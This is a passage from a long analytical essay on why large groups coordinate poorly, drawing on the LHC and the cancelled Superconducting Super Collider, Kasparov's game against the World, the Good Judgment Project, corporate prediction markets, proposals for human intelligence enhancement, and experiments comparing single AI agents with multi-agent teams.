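The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Two of its experiments, ATLAS and CMS, each had about 3,000 scientists when they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Their work divides well because a detector consists of layers that measure different things, so institutes in different countries can build them separately. Each collision is also independent of the others, so thousands of computers can analyze them at the same time. The two experiments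 checked each other by looking for the same particle with different detectors. These thousands of scientists were testing a prediction that a handful of theorists had made in 1964.

Physics World, in a review of a book about the failed American collider, attributes the success of Europe's collider partly to organization. One physicist, Lyn Evans, managed its construction from 1993 until 2008 with strong support from CERN's management, and the participating countries were essentially equal partners. The European collider still ran over budget and cost more than $10 billion.

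Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in October 1993, before it was finished. The project had to coordinate ordinary construction, magnet manufacturing and detector building, each of which cost over a billion dollars. American physicists had never managed anything on that scale, according to *Building the Superconducting Super Collider, 1989-1993*. An American Physical Society report quotes a speaker who said that the manager responsible for designing the superconducting magnets had no experience with magnets or very low temperatures. Second-level managers also changed too often.

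The project lost some of the knowledge it needed. Physics Today's *Tunnel Visions* describes a faulty transfer of expertise from the group that designed the collider to the laboratory that was supposed to build it. This resembles the handoffs in Ought's relay experiment, except that the collider's participants were professionals with years to prepare. Riordan reports that the project also lacked a fully validated system for tracking costs and schedules, which made it easy for opponents in Congress to attack.

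Politics also mattered. The Cold War had ended, Congress wanted to cut spending, and some physicists feared that the collider would take money from their own fields. The United States had also launched the project to regain its leadership in particle physics, which left other countries as junior partners. We cannot tell from one canceled project how much of the failure was due to politics and how much to coordination. But Physics Today's *A Bridge Too Far* (2016) concludes that the project was beyond what American particle physicists could manage, and that a smaller collider would have been much easier to achieve. If that is right, the physicists ended up with no collider because they tried to grow faster than they could organize themselves.

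## Evidence on strategy and judgment: chess, forecasting and firms

Strategy may be harder than research to divide among many people, because someone has to choose a single plan, often within days. The Manhattan Project could build plants for three methods of producing bomb material and see which worked, but a general with one army can carry out only one plan of attack, and a company that can afford one new factory has to pick one site. Planners also keep a plan secret from most of the people who might improve it, because an opponent who learns of it can prepare.

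People in the same organization also want different things. A sales director whose bonus depends on this year's revenue and a research director who wants a bigger laboratory may support different strategies even if they agree on every fact. They can't settle the matter by checking a proof, as mathematicians who disagree about a theorem can.

Voting doesn't always resolve such conflicts, as Condorcet's paradox shows. Suppose three directors must choose between expanding abroad, cutting prices and buying a rival. The first ranks the plans in that order. The second prefers cutting prices, then buying the rival, then expanding. The third prefers buying the rival, then expanding, then cutting prices. Two of the three prefer expanding to cutting prices, two prefer cutting prices to buying the rival, and two prefer buying the rival to expanding. Whichever plan the company adopts, a majority would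 rather have a different one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

### Kasparov against the World

Teammates in a chess game at least want the same result. On June 21, 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. After each of his moves, four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a reply, and the public had until the next morning to vote for one of those or any other move. Microsoft played the move with the most votes. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters over the game's four months.

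Most voters contributed no analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95% of them saw only the moves the coaches suggested. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Weak players did little harm, because their votes scattered. If 40% of voters had picked at random among 30 legal moves, their votes would have given each move little more than 1% of the total, and the other 60% would still have decided between the coaches' moves.

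Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion and one of the coaches, did the most to coordinate the crowd. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the world*, most of the other experts ignored the bulletin board. Krush collected its best ideas in a public tree of moves and countermoves, so people didn't have to analyze lines that others had already refuted. She also worked with grandmasters such as Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was under way. According to Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, she used an old pocket chess set to find the new queen move she proposed for move 10. It narrowly won the vote, and from then until move 50 the World played every move she recommended.

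At that point the World still had a good chance of a draw, but its coordination began to fail. At move 51 a weaker move narrowly beat the one that the bulletin board supported, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible until a team member showed otherwise by casting 5% of the votes at move 53. At move 52 two other coaches disagreed with Krush, and their inferior move won the vote. Marko and Haworth think the World could probably still have drawn at move 54, but it chose a losing pawn move. At move 58 a delayed email kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

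Skeptics cite Kasparov's game against the World as evidence that thousands of people cannot outplay one genius. But Nielsen thinks the World played better than any of its members could have, and arguably better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his best. A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay credits Krush, Khalifman and the slow pace. With a day for each move, everyone could consult books and try out moves on a real board, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

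The same commenter put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 below. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>) of the available points. Krush's expected score against Kasparov was therefore 9 to 15%, and Khalifman's was about 30%. A close game would have been remarkable for Krush alone, but it is less surprising for several grandmasters working together and using computers.

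Krush, her trainers and Khalifman never played Kasparov without the bulletin board, which would have settled the argument. Coordination seems to have mattered, since the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World team that was much less organized. But the useful thinking probably came from a few dozen people, and most of the 50,000 voters only endorsed it. The World also had a day for each decision, compared with a few minutes for a tournament player, but it had to plan in public while Kasparov read the discussion.

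### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments can include control groups, which the chess game lacked. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency asked five university groups to compete at predicting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

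In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25. Some in each group also took about 45 minutes of training in probability. At the end of the year, they picked the top 2%, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, and put them into five teams of 12.

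The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability forecast for each possible outcome and the result (1 if that outcome happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (0.1 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

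| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
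| Year 2, in teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks of the second year, untrained people working alone did about as well as if they had always given a 56% chance to the outcome that happened. The equivalent figure was 63% for trained teams and 69% for superforecasters.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that teamwork helped. In the first year, the gain was small in a question's first week and much larger by its last, when members had had time to find and share news. Some of the gain may have come from lessons that only the teams received, on how to explain forecasts and criticize them constructively. Team members also had no reason to mislead one another, because they all wanted the same low score.

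The superforecasters' advantage is harder to explain. They worked far harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Nobody randomly assigned superforecasters to work alone, so we can't separate the effects of their ability and effort from the benefit of working with each other. Luck was not the main cause, since *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate for two years in a row.

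These scores are all for individuals, and the Project improved on them by combining forecasts statistically. Its best algorithm weighted some forecasters more than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the combined figure toward 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense when people know different things. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence that alone justifies 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but all the evidence together justifies about 93%.

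*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by canceling noise, while more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. The choice of method can matter as much as the size of the crowd. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017), an experiment with over 2,400 people, prices in a betting market were more accurate than the simple average of a poll. But in a later study, described in Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a sophisticated way of combining polls did about as well as the best kind of market.

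Good forecasting methods can still score badly on a surprising event. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A low probability may still have been right, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

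### When forecasters share a mistake

Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. If each person's error has variance σ<sup>2</sup> and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

σ<sup>2</sup>(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

When the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.25, the average of a hundred forecasts still has about half of one person's typical error, compared with a tenth if the errors were independent. Averaging a million forecasts would reduce the error hardly any further.

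Recent forecasts about AI seem to have contained a large shared error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

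Todd also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

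These misses are not independent, because all the questions depended on how fast AI improved. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Still, the Good Judgment Project had taught some of its volunteers to avoid predicting too much change, a habit that probably improves forecasts in ordinary years but makes them worse when a trend speeds up. Todd admits placing many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. An organization that relied on superforecasters' estimates would have been badly prepared for the change that mattered most to its strategy.

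### Prediction markets inside firms

A company can also collect forecasts from its own staff, who may know about problems that senior managers never hear about. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 54 cents, the traders collectively give the event about a 54% chance.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, traders predicted weekly sales of six vehicle lines with a mean squared error about a quarter lower than that of the company's expert forecaster, which means their typical errors were about 14% smaller. The comparison covers only 13 weeks, so chance could explain the difference. The markets' mean squared error was 27% lower at Google, and 8 to 9% lower at Koch, than that of experts who had estimated the likely range of results.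 The experts at Google and Koch may have put less effort into their estimates than Ford's did.

Other markets did worse. Ford employees traded on which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and they priced features with lukewarm support far too high. At Google, traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to impress managers. Other knowledgeable employees made money by betting against the optimists, and the bias had disappeared by the end of the period studied.

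Google also had fewer independent opinions to draw on than it had employees. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make similar trades.

The forecasts sometimes changed what managers did. For six consecutive quarters, Google had missed its goal of hiring a particular senior executive, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. Another executive joked to the whole company about the traders' pessimism, then announced changes to the plan and to the kind of candidate Google wanted. Google met the goal that quarter. Managers had learned from the market that the search would probably fail, but they still had to work out how to fix it.

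*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than two dozen large companies that have tried prediction markets and reports that most used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market apparently ended along with the academic collaboration behind it, and Google's first one closed after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues are much less sure why firms drop these markets. Markets take work to maintain, and it is hard to write questions that are both precise and useful for a decision. A 20% improvement in decisions might also be too small for anyone to notice.

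Conflicting interests are another likely reason. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it predicted trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have wanted to hide bad news, or they may have already known about the problem and worried about morale. Public companies also face a legal risk, because an accurate internal forecast can be inside information. Google ran no markets on the results that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

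### Choosing a plan

Groups that estimate well can still choose bad plans, because plans can't always be averaged the way estimates can. If advisers estimate sales of 900 and 1,100, a manager can plan for 1,000. But if they are split between a cheap phone and a luxury one, the manager gains nothing by aiming for the middle, which may be worse than either.

Skeptics think firms often follow a worse strategy than their ablest employee would have chosen. This is plausible, but stories about brilliant employees whom nobody listened to are weak evidence for it, because after any disaster at a large firm, someone will probably seem to have predicted it, even if only by luck. If 1,000 employees predicted the outcomes of ten decisions by tossing coins, about one would get all ten right and another ten would get nine.

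The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by choosing its best forecasters first and then testing them on new questions. A firm can't easily do the same with strategists, because it makes few major decisions, waits years for the results, and never learns what the rejected plans would have achieved. In chess, by contrast, analysts could check the moves the World had not played.

The forecasting results support the skeptics' view that adding people is a poor substitute for choosing them well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a 2026 tournament for AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points below a team of ten professional human forecasters, which is close to a tie, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals. However, superforecasters did their best work in teams of 12, so the results don't favor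 relying on a single excellent forecaster either.

A large group could have a few people invent plans and many people estimate what each plan would achieve. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments work this way, using markets to predict national welfare under each policy and adopting whichever policy has the best prediction. Forecasters would need to answer conditional questions, such as what a company's profits will be if it buys its rival. AI programs now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

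Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the plans the company rejected. Conditional markets usually cancel trades on those plans, so traders learn only from the plan the company adopts. A company can't show a large crowd a plan that depends on surprise, and the few people allowed to judge it may be the ones who wrote it.

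## Whether networks of enhanced people would coordinate better

Teams of superforecasters beat ordinary teams by a wide margin. But an institution can recruit only people who exist, and the most intelligent person alive is probably about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Some writers therefore want to raise that limit by enhancing human intelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he puts this level at one person in 10<sup>12</sup>, so there is about a 1% chance that anyone alive today has reached it. It would correspond to an IQ of 205, far beyond what any test can measure. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (human intelligence amplification and existential risk), he argues that "millions of geniuses" could cure cancer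 and aging, which would remove much of the motive for building AGI. The essay doesn't estimate the coordination costs among them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a narrower aim. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want enhanced researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making a superintelligence pursue goals that are good for people. These researchers would be a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann, and they would prepare the way for superintelligence instead of replacing it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the group as a "crack team" in one place and as a large number of researchers working for years or decades in another. Its size affects how hard coordination would be, since 20 people form 190 pairs and 2,000 form nearly two million. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether the plan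 would work, and they want governments to shut down the AI companies first, because they don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race.

Enhanced people do not exist, and it is unclear how soon they could. Benson-Tilsen favors germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome has many variants linked to high IQ. In his example, parents or doctors apply ten standard deviations of selection to a genetic score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ. The child gains 10 × √(1/9), or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 IQ points. He gives this as a minimum, but it is less than half of what an average family would need to reach his target. Reaching it would take about twice as much selection, or a score that explains about half the variation. The variants' effects would also have to keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

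In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one estimate is that a program with up to a billion dollars could have the technique in five to ten years. The children would then have to grow up. Another commenter guesses that useful gains are about 50 years away. The claims below about how enhanced people would work together are therefore extrapolated, mostly from people of ordinary ability.

### Fewer mistakes in long chains of work

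The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's step, on average. Leaving out equipment, *n* workers who each do one step can expect to produce

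*nB* × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*n*</sub>

where *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. If everyone is equally reliable and any mistake is fatal, the chance of success is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps | Success if each step is 99% reliable | Success if each step is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

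People who make a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete a chain of steps ten times as long with the same chance of success. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one within a chain, and finds that more capable workers will take on products with more steps. If enhancement made people more reliable, the largest projects, where coordination is hardest, would therefore benefit most.

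Ordinary institutions can also reduce mistakes by checking work. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten errors and the first worker corrects them, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, though this takes the reviewer's time. Adding people can therefore make up for lower ability, and enhanced people would have a real advantage only with mistakes that ordinary reviewers miss.

Yudkowsky and Soares have mistakes of this kind in mind when they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a theory that felt like deep insight from one that would turn lead into gold. They hope enhanced people might reach the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. This is possible, but high ability hasn't reliably had that effect so far, since even Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy.

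Because the model multiplies workers' skills, it also implies that the most skilled people should work together. Suppose two workers are 90% reliable, two are 50% reliable, and each product takes two steps, one per worker. Pairing like with like yields on average 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products per round, while mixed pairs yield 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If workers can spot and discard a spoiled item between steps, Kremer finds that the most reliable people belong at the end, where mistakes waste the most work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. Research may also need its best people at the start, since choosing how to divide a problem is often the hardest part.

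Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* combines Kremer's model with Becker and Murphy's division of labor. In a larger team, each person handles fewer tasks and is less likely to make a mistake, but more people could make one. In Rauh's main example, a team of *n* people succeeds with probability 1/(*Dn*), where a higher *D* means more error-prone work. A successful team's output grows as *n*<sup>1+γ</sup>, where γ measures how much specialization helps. Expected output therefore grows as *n*<sup>γ</sup>, so γ is the returns exponent. More reliable people would lower *D* and raise expected output at every team size, but they would not change the exponent. This result depends on the formula Rauh chose, though it shows that better people do not automatically increase the returns to scale.

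### Needing fewer people

Enhancement might reduce coordination costs most by reducing the number of people who need to coordinate. In the earlier example of a problem that takes 60 years of learning, two enhanced people who learned three times as fast could replace the team of six. Each would also be more likely to know everything a given insight requires. Nobody knows how much faster enhanced people would learn, and they would also add to the stock of knowledge faster. If the problem came to require 120 years of learning, it would take four enhanced people, who form six pairs.

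More capable people can also shorten serial tasks, which adding more people cannot do. Someone who finds the next step of an argument in a week instead of a year saves that time even if no one else can help. But more capable people can't shorten a step that consists of waiting for a patient to recover or a crop to grow.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against enhancement, including some he thinks are false or overstated. One is that ideas about alignment depend on one another, so newcomers have to learn which approaches others have ruled out before they can do anything useful. He accepts that more researchers could search more widely, but expects them to duplicate one another's work, so that a few extremely able people would help more than many fairly able ones.

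Such work may also depend on patience, humility and good judgment, which are less closely tied to IQ. Suppose technical problem solving takes up 60% of a project's time and enhanced people do it ten times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes only about 2.2 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula.

### How fast people can talk

People transmit information at much the same rate in very different languages. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research agency CNRS, describes a 2019 study of 17 languages by Coupé, Oh and colleagues. A syllable carries about 5 bits in some languages, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely syllables, and up to 8 bits in others. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the rate is about 39 bits per second in all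 17 languages.

The mechanics of speech may not be what limits how fast people communicate. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, reports that signers produce about two signs per second and that sign languages seem to convey meaning about as fast as spoken ones. But fluency does affect the rate. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* finds that people using a second language speak more slowly and pack less information into each syllable. Meetings would therefore be slower at an institute that recruits the best minds from every country, since many of them would be using a second language.

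If enhancement made people think faster but not talk faster, talking would take up most of their time. A 100-hour job might consist of 80 hours of thinking and 20 of conversation. People who thought ten times as fast would finish it in 28 hours, a speedup of only 3.6 times, and would spend 71% of that time talking.

This calculation assumes that enhanced people would need as many words as before, but they might need fewer. The 39 bits measure how hard it is to guess the next syllable, not how much a listener learns. Two mathematicians can refer in a few syllables to a theorem that would take a beginner months to understand. People who share more knowledge can therefore say more in the same time. Enhanced people could gain a lot from this, but only if they had learned the same subjects, and a team whose members all know the same things loses the benefit of specialization.

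### Cooperation in repeated games

More capable people might also find it easier to keep agreements. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this in experiments with 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main comparison, participants took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play a game in groups of people with similar scores. They were not told how the groups had been chosen.

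They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each. A player who always defected, against a partner who cooperated in the first round and then always defected, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

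The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the 45-minute session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, for an immediate gain of two points, and these small lapses led to retaliation and added up. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, ability made no significant difference to how well people coordinated. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from carrying out a strategy consistently, much as reliable workers have an advantage in Kremer's model.

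Higher ability did not make people generally more cooperative. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both high-scoring and low-scoring groups, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. An institution whose members expect to leave soon could have the same problem, however intelligent they are.

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, comparing groups separated by IQ with mixed groups. Players in the lower half, with IQs of about 76 to 106, learned to cooperate much more in mixed groups. Those in the upper half, at about 102 to 127, earned somewhat less in mixed groups than among themselves, but average earnings were higher in the mixed groups. This complicates Kremer's advice to put the best people together, because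 separating them removes the people from whom others learn to cooperate.

The upper half also became less willing to resume cooperation after a partner defected when they played in mixed groups, which Proto and colleagues attribute to their partners making more mistakes. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that revealing players' scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because abler players trusted weaker partners less. In a game where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, abler players tried to force their favorite outcome when the two outcomes were not very unequal, but gave way when the inequality was greater. In a society with enhanced people, colleagues would often know or guess who was enhanced.

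These experiments are weak evidence about people with an IQ of 205. The highest scores in Heidelberg were less than two standard deviations above the mean, and the abler groups already cooperated most of the time, so further enhancement could hardly increase cooperation in this game. Real institutions have many members, and it is often unclear who did what. In Rauh's model, shirking need not limit a firm's size if managers can see each person's output, but if they can see only the team's output, the pay needed to keep people working rises steeply as the team grows. A research team usually has one joint result, and enhancement wouldn't make it easier to tell who deserved the credit. The evidence on group intelligence doesn't help much either, because it is disputed and comes from very small groups of ordinary people.

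### Linking brains directly

Enhanced people might get around the limits of speech by connecting their brains. In the scheme Benson-Tilsen describes, electrodes read signals from neurons in one brain and stimulate neurons in another. Such a link could be faster than speech, save people the work of turning thoughts into words, and transmit mental activity that they can't put into words.

Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections. Benson-Tilsen thinks that linking distant areas within one brain would probably take more than a million to improve problem solving greatly. A link between two people might need about a hundredth as many, so he expects it to be feasible soon and worth trying. But he sees no clear reason why linking people would make them much better at solving philosophical problems, and in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) he writes that it might not be much more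 interesting than talking.

Benson-Tilsen cites a figure of more than 200 million nerve fibers between the two halves of one brain. An implant with 10,000 connections would provide one for every 20,000 of those fibers, and a million connections would provide one for every 200. If the one-mind argument is right that deep insights depend on the huge flow of information inside a single brain, two people joined by such an implant would still be much more like two people than one. However, the number of fibers isn't a direct measure of useful information, and a smaller number of well-placed connections might do more than the ratio suggests.

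Adding connections is also dangerous. According to Benson-Tilsen, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so nobody could safely scale them up to millions. The electrodes also don't reproduce the signals that a receiving neuron sends back, which may matter for learning.

Experiments have been far more modest. Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* describes one in which three people had to decide whether to rotate a block. Two senders could see whether the block needed rotating. Each looked at one of two flashing lights to signal "rotate" or "don't rotate", and sensors on the scalp picked up the difference in brain activity. A computer passed each choice to the third person by either sending a magnetic pulse to the brain or sending none. The experiment shows that a link is possible, but speech would have been much faster.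 Each signal carried at most one bit, which speech conveys in about a fortieth of a second.

If engineers solved all these problems, a link might cut the time each contact takes to a tenth. In the earlier example, where keeping in touch with a colleague takes 1% of a person's time, the best group size would then rise from about 50 to about 500, and output from 25 people's worth of work to 250. This tenfold gain assumes that contact time is spent mainly on sending messages, but a mathematician who receives a colleague's argument in a second may still need a week to decide whether it is right.

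### Abler rivals

People who are better at cooperating may also be better at competing. Benson-Tilsen considers whether ordinary people might find it harder to tell when enhanced people were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Countries might fight over who gets the technology. Better coordination could also serve a harmful purpose. In his example, scattered groups trying to build AGI might use difficult new ideas to join forces.

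The first enhanced people might also agree with one another too much. Benson-Tilsen warns that if they formed a close community, they could make the same mistakes and do less to correct them, while everyone else trusted them too readily. Adding more of them would then barely improve the group's judgment, just as adding forecasters who share a mistake barely improves a forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a group of enhanced researchers would have conflicting incentives and that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They expect these problems to be manageable if the researchers start out altruistic, become more intelligent only gradually, and work in a well-designed institution. The last condition assumes much of what is in doubt, because ordinary people would have to design that institution before any enhanced people existed to help.

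In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen responds to such worries by arguing that improving society's judgment and institutions is a hard intellectual task, so abler people should be better at it. They might invent new ways of working together, as programmers did with git, a system for combining changes to shared code. This may be the best reason to expect enhancement to lower coordination costs. But ordinary people could use many of those inventions too, as programmers of all abilities use git, which would shrink an enhanced network's advantage over an ordinary one.

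A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts that intelligence helps much with strategy. By the reader's estimate, millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. This is weak evidence, because those people may think the danger is small or may prefer other work. Greater ability would not remove such differences in preference. The three directors in Condorcet's paradox make no errors of reasoning, and IQs of 205 would not resolve their disagreement.

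## What AI systems show by comparison

Enhanced people do not exist yet, but researchers can already experiment with teams of identical AI agents, a kind of group nobody could assemble from humans. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, and its developers can run as many copies as they can pay for. The copies are equally able, need no hiring and have no careers to protect. If a team of copies does worse than one copy working alone, the cause cannot be ambition or slow training, and a human institution will probably suffer a similar loss.

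### Dividing a fixed amount of thinking

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In others, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results, or the agents debated as equals, or both. Single agents and teams had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total amount of text for reasoning.

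The table gives one agent's success rate and the percentage by which two kinds of team did better or worse.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 0.32 | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 0.63 | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 0.52 | −15% | −3% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 0.34 | +2% | −19% |
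| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.57 | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis could be divided effectively among agents. A single agent searched for merger news and then company filings, but its research was too narrow. A team assigned the news, the filings and the effects on operations to separate agents, and a coordinator combined their findings.

In Minecraft, one agent could make a stone wall in three moves: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team of agents assigned one member to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, while a third did the only necessary work. The team used much of its text allowance on messages. An institution can avoid this loss by giving the whole task to one member, but then the others add nothing to that task.

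The total text allowance was fixed, so three agents working together each had about a third as much text for reasoning as one agent working alone. An institution that hires more people, by contrast, gets more thinking in total. These results therefore don't give a returns exponent, and they make teams look worse than they would if each new agent came with its own allowance.

The overhead was large even where teams did well. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Separate agents took 58% more turns, debating teams 263% more, and teams with a coordinator 285% more. Teams that combined a coordinator with debate took 515% more and did no better.

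Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents raised to the power 1.72. Doubling a team would multiply its turns by about 3.3, close to the fourfold increase in the pair-counting model. But they fitted the curve to averages for a few types of very small team. Teams of three took from 11 to 26 turns depending on how they were organized, so the curve reflects organization as well as size.

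Checking made a clear difference. Across all tasks, separate agents failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for a single agent and 54% for teams with a coordinator. On average, adding a coordinator made up for the loss from dividing the work but did not improve on a single agent's results.

Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, though the statistical term that tests it directly became uncertain when they accounted for similarities among results from the same kind of task. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best in teams of seven, while debating teams of a more capable one did best at a smaller size. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, more knowledge makes larger teams worthwhile. But agents of differing ability worked on the same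 tasks, and more capable ones might still benefit from a large team on a harder problem.

Teams of strong workers under a weaker coordinator also beat teams of weaker workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. An institute that promotes its best researchers into management may therefore be making a mistake, although one web-research test on AI agents is weak evidence for reorganizing people. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, which may work together better.

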